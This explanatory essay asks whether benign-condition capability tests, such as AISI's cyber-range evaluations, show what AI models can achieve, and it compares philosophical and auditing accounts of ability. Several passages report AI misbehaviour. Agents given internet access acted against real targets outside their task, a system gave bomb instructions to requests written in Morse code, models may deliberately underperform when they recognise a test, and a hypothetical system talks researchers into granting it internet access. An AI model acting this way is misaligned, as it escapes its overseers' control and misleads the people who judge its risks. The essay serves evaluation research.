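# Whether capability tests under benign conditions show what an AI model can achieve

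## What do capability tests measure, and what is concluded from them?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests. They give a model tasks in fields like hacking or weapons design, count how often it succeeds, and use the results to judge how dangerous the model could be if misused. Many of these tests run the model under benign conditions, roughly as an ordinary, well-meaning user would, with the released version, default settings, modest effort and budget, and a controlled environment. But the conclusions tend to be about unusual users who intend harm. A developer may infer from a poor score that a model cannot help anyone mount a serious cyberattack, and release it on that basis. How well that inference holds up depends on exactly what the testers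 tested and concluded, and both are easy to state loosely.

### Models, systems and safeguards

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs improve. A system is one or more models joined to other software, and it is what the public uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

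A prompt is the input to a model. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the product's operator places before the user's words. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so it can work through a long task instead of answering once. An agent is a model that pursues a goal this way with little supervision. Models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word, and the token budget is the number of tokens a model may use on one attempt. Every token uses computing power, so the budget also indicates how much computing power the testers allowed. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, which changes its weights.

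Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. One is refusal, where the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Others sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past these measures.

Interpreting a test result requires distinguishing the model from the system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the weights as part of the model, and a stored system prompt or a database the model consults as part of the surrounding system. By that rule, a trained refusal is part of the model, but a separate filter is not. A tester who gets no dangerous answers from a commercial chatbot has tested the whole system, and cannot tell from the answers alone whether the model lacked the knowledge, declined to share it, or produced an answer that a filter blocked.

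### Why developers and governments test for dangerous abilities

General-purpose models pick up abilities that their developers did not intend and sometimes do not notice. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed that developers test for dangerous abilities and tie their decisions to the results. The 21 researchers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups, were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The results would inform whether and how to train a new model, whether and when to release it, what to report to outsiders, and how tightly to secure it. A worrying result could delay a training run or stop one already under way.

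Developers now act on the results of capability tests. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra, then unreleased, had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI responded by scaling up the testing of its safeguards and security controls.

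Shevlane and colleagues distinguish how far a model is capable of causing extreme harm from how far it has the propensity to do so, meaning a tendency to apply its capabilities harmfully. *Evaluated Properties*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, describes a model that can write malicious code when told to but does not do so unprompted. Refusals concern propensity, since a model that declines a question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI later reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its older model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement in a safeguard, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how much damage the answers to the remaining 8.5% could do. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures that separately. Knowledge scores alone overstate the risk because a model may refuse to give the hazardous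 facts it has learned, while refusal rates alone understate it because a model that refuses most questions may still give usable help on the few it answers.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. A test that simulates only a friendly user is therefore hard to reconcile with this rule. The paper instead recommended deliberately searching for bad results, using prompt engineering and fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities, and testing both with and without added tools and filters. It also recommended testing throughout development, because a finished product that the developer has fine-tuned for safety may give a poor picture of the underlying model.

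The same paper lists six limits of this approach. First, risk depends on factors beyond the AI system: a model might use other, later models as tools, or society might be less resilient than expected. Second, nobody can foresee every route to extreme harm. Third, some properties are hard to uncover, either because no one has yet found how to elicit an ability or because a model recognises the test and behaves well until it ends. Fourth, some abilities appear only at larger scale, so tests on small models are a poor guide to what large ones will do. Fifth, there were few outside auditors in 2023. Sixth, decision-makers may trust the results too much and release a risky model "under a false sense of security". The shortage of auditors can be fixed with money and time, but the first limit is harder to overcome because testing a model by itself can't show what people and other machines will later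 do with it.

### Five respects in which conditions can be benign

"Benign" covers several choices that testers make separately.

| Respect | Benign | Demanding |
|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | Asks plainly, for a legitimate purpose, and accepts a refusal | Wants the harmful result, disguises or splits up the request, keeps trying |
| Elicitation | One sensible prompt and a standard scaffold | Long work on prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training |
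| The version tested | As released, with refusals and filters on | Safeguards off or removed |
| Resources | A small token budget and few attempts | As much as a well-funded attacker would pay for |
| The environment | A closed simulation with few tools and no opposition | The access an attacker would have, against a target with real defences |

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) cover part of this list in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. Under "operational context", they ask testers to record how they accessed the model, its settings, its tools and its token or query limits. Their framework puts prompting techniques under another heading and has no heading for what the user is trying to achieve.

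Elicitation, the deliberate effort to get a model's best performance, can greatly affect test results even when the model stays the same. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason in steps. Anyone who had tested it with plain questions before then would have underestimated what it could do. According to a footnote in *Evaluated Properties*, testers of dangerous capabilities try to elicit the maximum, whereas testers of capabilities in general often use only as much effort as people will use in practice.

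The resources a model is given can vary widely within a single set of tests. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports limits of 2.5 million tokens per attempt on easier hacking puzzles, 50 million on harder ones and 100 million on simulated networks, where performance was still rising at the limit.

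A controlled environment can raise or lower a model's score. A simulated network without defenders is easier to attack than most real ones, but a model without internet access lacks a resource (an "affordance") that a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened access before resuming most of its work. Testers thus have a good reason, unrelated to accuracy, to restrict the environment.

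A test can be benign in one respect and demanding in another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, on every completed run. AISI had told the models to attack the network and had switched off their cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, at a cost of $168. It also reports that no security team watched the network, one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. The missing defenders and the better starting position made the task easier than a real attack. However, better scaffolding,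 bigger budgets or a human guide could have improved the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The results can therefore understate the models' skill and still overstate what an attacker would achieve with it.

### From a score to a harm

People who argue from a test that a model is dangerous start with its score on a proxy task, a safe or simpler task that stands in for the harmful one. They infer from the score that the model has an ability, then that some actor could use that ability, and then that harm could result. People stop at different steps when they report what a test found, so it helps to distinguish four claims: the model did the task in this test, it can do the task, someone could use it to cause harm, and nobody could use it to cause harm.

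Suppose testers build a mock company network of thirty computers. They put the released version of a model in an ordinary scaffold, give it a junior employee's login and allow it five million tokens per attempt. They tell it that this is an authorised security exercise and ask it to copy a file from the payroll server, then take control of the backup server. Nobody defends the network. The model copies the payroll file in four of ten attempts and never gains control of the backup server.

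The claim "It did this here" records only that those runs produced four copies in ten attempts, with that version, budget and network. Even this modest claim requires checking how the model succeeded. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that very different routes to a solution can earn the same score, and that a model may have memorised an answer from its training data. Here the model might have found a password that the builders left in an open folder by mistake. The claim would then be true but not very interesting. The configuration error in Zero Energy was a similar accident, though the models still had a lot of hard work to do after it.

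Saying that a model can do a task, not just that it has done it, implies that it would succeed again at about the same rate, and on other networks like the one tested. Philosophers disagree about what it means to have an ability. Bengio and colleagues use a working definition in which capabilities are what something can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success proves a model can do at least that much, but that statistical prediction works only for tasks from the same set. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on further questions from that set, but its score doesn't support the same prediction about real networks, which don't come from such a set.

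What a test shows also depends on how broadly the result is described. The payroll result could be described as copying files inside a small undefended network, as breaking into company networks, or as cyberattack in general, and good evidence for the narrow description is weak evidence for the broader ones. AISI drew a narrow conclusion in April, after Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems to which someone had already gained access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

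The claim "someone could achieve harm with it" also depends on a person and on conditions outside the test. That person has to obtain the model, get it to cooperate, find a way into a real network (the testers supplied a login), stay ahead of the staff who defend it, and turn a stolen payroll file into money or damage. The invented test covers none of these steps. AISI made the same reservation about Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's warning that an attacker would still need to obtain initial access and avoid or outpace a security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre went further in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, denying that the result proves AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

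But a user can also supply an ability that the model lacks, as Shevlane and colleagues observe, or get it from other people or other AI systems. A criminal who knows backup software well might take over the one step at which the model in the invented test kept failing. Someone may therefore be able to cause harm with a model that can't complete the task alone, so a test of the model alone can overestimate or underestimate what people could do with it. Direct evidence would have to come from tests that include people, and Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker.

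"Nobody could" is a rule-out claim, which one person with one working method is enough to disprove. The evidence for it in the invented test is the model's ten failures on the backup server. The model may have lacked the skill, but it may equally have run out of tokens, refused because seizing backups looks like the start of an extortion attack, or got stuck at an earlier step. When Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, AISI declined to infer that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network on the way there. Even if the testers excluded all the other explanations and established that the model lacks the skill, they would not know whether a criminal who has that skill could succeed with the model's help.

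In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" without claiming that the ability was present or absent. It treated this uncertainty as sufficient reason to test its safeguards harder.

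## What is the difference between having an ability and achieving something with it?

In the invented test, the model never gained control of the backup server, and its score didn't show whether it lacked the skill or something in the set-up got in its way. To tell which, testers need an account of what it means for a model to have a skill and still fail. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, gives one for language models. Roughly, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Most of the paper is about what "reliably" and "tried" could mean for a computer program.

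### What a claim about ability leaves out

Nobody can check a claim such as "this model can pass the bar exam" without filling in some details. Harding and Sharadin illustrate these details with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A tester hands him vases one at a time. Each vase is a query, an occasion for him to show the ability. The success condition is that his verdict matches what the tester already knows about the vase. The background conditions are the rest of the situation, such as how good the light is, how long he may look, and whether he may handle the vase.

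Poorly chosen queries can spoil the test in any light. If the tester uses vases from the Yuan dynasty, Kevin's success is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Every proxy task has this weakness, so the same test can be good for one purpose and bad for another. For example, a general set of film reviews may be a poor test for a model that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies.

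If a language model is being tested on adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34. A prompting strategy turns the pair into text the model can take as input, perhaps "What is 23 + 34?", and the model succeeds if it outputs 57. A different strategy would turn the same pair into different text and might get a different answer, so the prompting strategy is a background condition. For Harding and Sharadin, the background conditions also include the software that splits text into tokens, the procedure for picking each next token, the system prompt, any content filters, and any program that acts on the output. They use "model" to mean only the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token that could come next.

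### Luck, distraction and the wrong reasons

A single success is weak evidence that a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the right answer is ten tokens long, UNIFORM produces that answer with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰. Because this probability is not zero, UNIFORM could in principle match anything a language model writes, but it would be absurd to credit it with the language model's abilities. They conclude that success is better evidence of an ability the more reliably it occurs across many queries.

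*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. The model has a stable capability if the probability is above the higher threshold, success is practically impossible if it is below the lower one, and many tasks fall in between. But the right threshold depends on what the user needs. A model that solves a task on 1% of attempts is useless to an accountant who has to trust every answer, whereas someone who can make 200 independent attempts and recognise a good result has about an 87% chance of getting at least one. Harding and Sharadin concede the point in a footnote, saying that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, any situation in which the model uses them may be a concern.

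A failure also doesn't always show that an ability is missing. If Kevin misjudges a vase because he is distracted or the light is bad, he still has his eye for vases. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and its display on a particular occasion performance, a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Language models perform very differently under different conditions. Step-by-step prompts and jailbreaks change their results, and in one case splitting the text into tokens differently raised scores on abstract puzzles. Harding and Sharadin hold that in all these cases only the way of eliciting the ability changed.

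*Position* (2025) describes a simple mathematical version of this idea from educational testing, one of several theories that evaluators of AI might adapt. Each question requires certain skills. Someone who has all of them answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Someone who lacks any of them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. If s is 0.1 and g is 0.25, a single answer, right or wrong, can't establish whether a person has the skills. Asking a person more questions usually evens out the slips, but a badly chosen prompt can make a model slip on every question, and a longer test with the same prompt won't correct for that.

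Even reliable success can happen for the wrong reason. Kevin may have seen all the test vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be separating worn vases from pristine ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin give two similar cases for a model. In one, a user tells it to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. In the other, the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, asks for the same sum, and gets 57 by chance. The model gives the right answer both times without adding the two numbers.

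Real tests have gone wrong like this. BERT, an early Google language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Researchers found that its success came largely from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. Another group found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

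### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin suggest that people who build and test models mostly work with a simple definition, that a model can do something if it reliably does it under some background conditions. This definition allows for Kevin's bad light, because he would do well in good light, but it also gives full credit for memorised answers. They therefore add a condition. A model is able to do X if there are background conditions in which, reliably across the queries, it succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They call this kind of output "trying", but their account does not depend on whether a model can really try.

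To find out whether an output is directed at X, a tester makes small edits to the input. The output should change when the edit matters to X and stay the same when it doesn't. If the model is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should give a new answer, while replacing "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model told to output 57 fails because it still outputs 57 when the numbers change. A model that picks a random number fails because its answer may change with the rewording. An output can pass this test and still be wrong, as when a model is trying to add but always gets sums slightly too high.

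The evaluation protocol then runs as follows:

1. Decide what counts as a query and as success, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn every query into an input, run the model on it, and record the output.
4. Check each output with a test of trying fixed in advance, and throw away the outputs that fail.
5. Look at how often the model succeeds on what is left. If it succeeds reliably in at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it does not.

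Step 4 matters most when a model refuses. Suppose a tester makes 100 requests, the model refuses 92, and six of its eight answers are correct. The raw score is 6%, but the model succeeds on 75% of the requests it attempts. If only attempts can succeed, the relation is

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt), or 0.06 = 0.08 × 0.75.

Harding and Sharadin interpret common techniques by separating the probability that a model attempts a task from the probability that an attempt succeeds. Developers train models to refuse partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. For harmful requests, this mostly lowers the probability of an attempt and leaves the probability of success, given an attempt, unchanged. A jailbreak raises the probability of an attempt again, and asking for reasoning in steps raises the probability that an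 attempt succeeds. Testing the released version with plain requests measures only the product of the two probabilities, so a model with a low score may still be very good at the task on the rare occasions it attempts it. Success on eight attempts, for example, would be weak evidence of this, and the model may have answered only the easiest requests. Harding and Sharadin advise caution where a model attempts only a narrow range of queries.

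The perturbation test has acknowledged limits. It can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. In translation, almost any rewording changes the task, so the tester has almost no irrelevant changes to make. Behaviour may also fit several explanations equally well, and choosing between them may require examining the model's internals.

If training worked so well that no prompt ever led a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it could still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers raised this objection in the 1960s against conditional accounts of human ability, which say that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) revise the condition so that a person can do X if some action is practically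 available to them and they would do X if they tried that action. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this revision, and suggest measuring how available an action is to a model by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it.

Philosophers dispute whether the repair works. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that it doesn't escape the original objection. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, object that the best recent theories of this type take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. Testers can still measure attempts and successes separately, but they have no agreed definition of ability with which to judge a developer's claim that its refusal training has removed an ability rather than merely hidden it.

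### Denying an ability

On this account, a tester can show that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds, but showing that it lacks the ability requires establishing that no such conditions exist. Step 2 of the protocol calls for testing "several" sets, and failures in several sets don't prove the universal claim in step 5. The number of possible conditions is enormous because a prompting strategy can be any rule for turning queries into inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts, even before varying the tools or the sampling.

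Harding and Sharadin mention that testers could fine-tune a model instead of searching for the best prompt. If a small amount of fine-tuning compared with the original training makes the model succeed, it probably had the ability already. This evidence is indirect, however, because on their view fine-tuning changes the function and so produces a different model.

Other definitions make it much easier to show that a model lacks an ability, but that finding then means less. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average score, over a range of queries and prompts, is significantly above a baseline and remains so under small changes of wording. Testers can estimate this average by sampling, so they can measure whether a model falls short. But if one prompt in a thousand unlocks a task completely and the rest do nothing, the average is 0.1%, even though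 anyone with the right prompt succeeds every time. The paper does distinguish latent abilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This is a sensible rule for reporting results, and it lets a laboratory determine whether a model can't do something in that sense. But it doesn't help show that misuse is ruled out, because people who misuse a model have no reason to follow the protocol. Ruling out misuse depends on whether the model could do the task under any conditions those people could create.

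### When the conditions do the work

It can also be too generous to say that a model has an ability because it would succeed under some conditions. Mandelkern and colleagues describe a small child, Susie, who has never got a dart to stick in the board and announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her dart might land there, but few people would agree that she is able to do it. Similarly, a tester can make a model look able to do arithmetic by using a prompting strategy that works out the sum itself and writes the answer into the prompt.

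Harding and Sharadin call such conditions gerrymandered. They exclude them by requiring that the model be trying to do the task, and a model that repeats a planted answer isn't trying to add. Whether the perturbation test catches this depends on how the tester applies it. If the strategy recalculates the answer for each query, then changing 23 to 24 in the question also changes the planted answer from 57 to 58. The model passes because its output changes only when it should. To detect the planted answer, the tester has to change the question without changing that answer, which requires suspecting that it is there. Harding and Sharadin make the more general point that the tester must find changes for which the rival explanations predict different outputs.

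Tools are a harder case, because a model can use them while plainly trying to do the task. A model might be unable to add six-digit numbers but able to send them to a calculator and report the result. Its outputs change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it passes the perturbation test without trickery. If the calculator is a background condition, it seems to follow that the model itself can add six-digit numbers, because it reliably does so under some conditions.

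They answer by asking what counts as part of the model. On what they call the fixed point perspective, this can reasonably include any feature that stays the same across all evaluations of the model, while features that testers vary are conditions. For example, a calculator would belong to the model if every evaluation included it. They add that very complex scaffolds, which chain many model calls together, are better seen as creating a new model. They regard the boundary as largely a convention that should be chosen to be useful to the science of evaluation.

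This works well enough for comparing models. It is riskier for claiming that a model cannot do something, because what counts as "the model" then depends partly on the testers' habits. If every tester left the same content filter on, the filter would count as part of the model, and "the model cannot do this" could be true until somebody copied the weights and ran them without the filter.

Testers can at least measure how much the conditions contribute. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, does this for tasks with prerequisites, meaning earlier steps on which the final one depends. It defines

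Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)),

the probability that the model succeeds at task X when the tester deliberately puts the prerequisites in state a. With nothing supplied, the result is the model's natural capability. With correct prerequisites supplied it is the intrinsic capability, and with false ones the resilience capability. A model with a natural capability of 30% and an intrinsic capability of 90% is good at the final step and usually fails before it gets there.

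Testers could use the same method for the industrial control equipment that Claude Mythos Preview never reached in AISI's test, by giving the model the access it had failed to gain and seeing what it did next. A high score would show that the model was skilled at that step, but not whether a real attacker could give the model that access.

### Generic and specific ability

Harding and Sharadin's definition is about generic ability, which isn't tied to a particular time or place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference between general and specific ability with a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability, which she would have if she were standing at the service line with a racquet and ball.

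The corresponding notion for a model is ability in a particular deployment. Harding and Sharadin test for it with the queries the model will receive in that deployment, hold fixed everything the user can't change, and make only perturbations that could occur there. In an ordinary web application, the user controls little besides the prompt. A model can lack an ability in a deployment that it has in general, or the reverse. Kevin, for example, can detect forgeries for an auctioneer without having the general skill if the auctioneer shows him only vases he has memorised.

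They also imagine a perfect content filter, which blocks every instance of some harmful output. The model and filter together can't produce the output, but the model alone keeps its generic ability. The filter masks that ability, as thick bubble wrap around a vase masks a person's ability to break it. The term "mask" comes from the "new dispositionalists". Vetter and Jaster (2017) explain in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that these philosophers regard an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. A test through such a filter can support the conclusion that users of this product won't get the output, but it provides very little evidence about the model without the filter.

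### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies and tests AI systems, drew similar distinctions to help auditors trace how an AI system comes to affect the world. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* defines three kinds of capability by the affordances, such as internet access, that a system has or could have.

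A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot that is saved on a disk and not running is still capable of chatting in this sense. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. If a system knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual capabilities. A system's reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current situation. For example, a system that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator online, so the addition is reachable.

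They too treat refusal as a matter of propensity, citing GPT-3.5, which usually refused to write harmful content although jailbreaks showed that it could.

The two accounts agree on a good deal. Contextual capability is close to ability in a particular deployment. Harding and Sharadin treat a content filter as something that masks an ability, while Sharkey and colleagues treat it as a guardrail that limits affordances. Both accounts distinguish refusal from inability. Sharkey and colleagues also state that behavioural tests can show that a system has an absolute capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. They hoped that studying models' internal structure would eventually fill this gap, but judged the methods of the time inadequate.

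The philosophers' account has no counterpart to reachable capability, a useful concept for anyone testing agents. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which it talks to researchers. The system can do little now, but it could do much more if it persuaded the researchers to connect it to the internet. A test that fixes the tools at the start and stops the agent from acquiring others measures only contextual capability.

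They also disagree about prompts. For Sharkey and colleagues, the system prompt and any database the system consults are part of the system, so changing them changes its absolute capabilities. Their example is a model with no skill at cyberattacks that gains some because its system prompt contains the manual for hacking software. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model is the same and the manual is a new background condition. Either way, a test without the manual doesn't settle what happens with it. On Sharkey and colleagues' view, the developer has made a new system and not tested it, while on Harding and Sharadin's, the developer's earlier claim about the model rested on too narrow a search.

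The line between affordances and capabilities is also less clear than the definitions suggest. A tool usually comes with a prompt that explains how to use it, and on Apollo's terms the tool adds an affordance while the prompt changes the absolute capabilities. Absolute capabilities also allow for "any hypothetical set" of affordances, including a calculator, so six-digit addition seems to be an absolute capability of almost any system that could operate one. The definition is as broad here as the philosophers' "some conditions exist", and it lacks a requirement of trying that would narrow it. This matters less to auditors than it would to philosophers, because auditors mainly want to know when a system's affordances have changed enough to call for a new audit.

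### What a user can do with a model

None of these definitions covers what a person could do with the model's help. Harding and Sharadin treat "user U can do X using model M" as a separate claim from "M can do X", and leave its analysis to another paper. They suggest, for example, that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it by itself. They also criticise the designers of HELM, a framework for testing language models, who gave all models the same prompts partly because they regarded prompts as user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin think this confuses what models can do with what users can do.

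A harmless example shows how some of these claims can be true and others false while the model stays the same. Suppose a language model finished its training before the current railway timetable came out. Its task is to plan a journey by listing trains that run, connect and reach a given destination by a given time. A railway company installs the model in a station kiosk, where travellers choose the destination and time from a menu. Two travellers, a retired railway clerk and a tourist, need to reach a village wedding by noon.

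At first the kiosk has no timetable, and the model lists trains that no longer run. The company then connects it to the live timetable, and it produces good plans in 19 cases out of 20. The plans change with the destination but not with the wording of the company's prompt, so the model passes the perturbation test. For Harding and Sharadin, the model had the generic ability all along, and the connection gave it the specific one. For Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo, planning was an absolute capability that became contextual. If the company had installed a web browser instead, planning would have been a reachable capability, because the model would first have had to find the timetable. If the company had pasted the timetable into the system prompt, Harding and Sharadin would still have seen only a change of conditions, but Sharkey and colleagues would have said that the model's absolute capabilities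 had grown.

If the model in the kiosk usually told travellers to ask the staff, that would be a propensity, and a tester would discard those replies. If only rival companies' trains served the village and a filter blocked them, the filter would mask the ability. When the company shuts the kiosk down at night, only the absolute capability remains. And if the timetable service returned finished itineraries and the model just read them out, the itineraries would come from the conditions rather than the model's ability.

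The two travellers, a clerk and a tourist, get different results from the model at the same kiosk. The clerk knows the current train times by heart but has forgotten which branch line serves the village. The model can supply the name of the line even without the timetable, so the clerk can complete the plan herself. The tourist doesn't know that two villages share the name, and picks the wrong one.

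| | Kiosk without a timetable | Kiosk with the live timetable |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | The model can't plan the journey there, but she can, using it | Both can |
| The tourist | Neither can | The model can plan the journey, but he can't, using it |

A claim about what a model can do is different from a claim about what a user can achieve with it. If a good enough user counted as part of the background conditions for the model's ability to plan a journey, then a model could do almost anything an expert could do, because the expert would supply whatever was missing. The distinction also clarifies what a claim that rules out misuse has to cover. Ruling out misuse means claiming that no user, with any tools they could get, could bring about the harm with the model's help. Testing the kiosk alone gives none of the information about the travellers that would be needed to support such a claim.

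A good plan also doesn't guarantee that the tourist reaches the wedding. He could choose the right village and still miss his connection, or the drivers could be on strike. The clerk's success doesn't show that she needed the model, either. Whether she did depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available. If a map on the platform shows the branch line, the kiosk gave her no uplift.

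## Why does a failed test show less than a successful one?

In the invented network test, the four copies of the payroll file are good evidence that the model can copy a file like that from a similar network. The ten failures on the backup server are much weaker evidence that it can't take over a server of that kind. This difference is central to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, in which Barnett and Thiergart consider how far governments and developers can rely on capability tests to prevent disasters.

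### Lower bounds without upper bounds

A success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failure sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the model's best performance. The model may later succeed with a better scaffold, extra training or an untried method. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them in several.

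A model can also learn from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might therefore look safe, yet become able to do the task once someone gives it the right examples.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes tests of four agents, built from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on tasks related to copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles. It warns that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", partly because better scaffolds and prompts could turn the same model into a more dangerous agent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests in general can't rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the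 system's release.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for the misuse of existing models. Attackers can use only the abilities that humans manage to elicit, so testers have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they don't have to find everything a model could do. If they are better and still can't find a way to cause harm with the model, they have some reason to think that attackers won't either. Testers can gain this advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training it for the dangerous task. They lose it if attackers get the weights, whether the developer published them or somebody stole them.

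Testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a government with large resources, and they can't easily find out how capable such a government is, because that information is secret. A skilled attacker might not use the model anyway, unless it offered something new or made an attack much cheaper. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could in principle meet the standard for misuse, but that the evaluations of 2024 were extremely likely to miss important abilities or routes to harm.

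This exception makes the rule-out claim easier to support, because testers only have to show that nobody with access to the model will find a method they missed, rather than that no method exists. That is still hard to show, especially as testers usually stop before release, while attackers can keep trying with tools developed later.

### Ordinary reasons for failing

For the backup server, the ordinary reasons why a capable model might fail include the following:

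| Possible reason | How it could happen here | What testers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt | The instructions don't make clear what counts as control of the server | Reword the task or add an example |
| Missing tool | The scaffold has no program for cracking passwords | Add the tools an attacker would have |
| Refusal | Seizing backups looks like the start of an extortion attack | Count refusals separately, or use a version that doesn't refuse |
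| Small budget | The model runs out of tokens on the way | Raise the limit and see whether results improve |
| One weak step | The model can't get past the server's login page | Start some attempts after that step |
| Faulty marking | The scoring program checks the wrong machine | Read the records of the runs |

Repeating a test does not correct faulty marking. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of models making many attempts at the same problem, reports that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at a school mathematics problem whose official answer was wrong. It was the only problem on which the model never produced the official answer.

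A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

None of this is evidence that a model has a hidden ability. The 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more general point that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous ability exists.

### Finding the weak component

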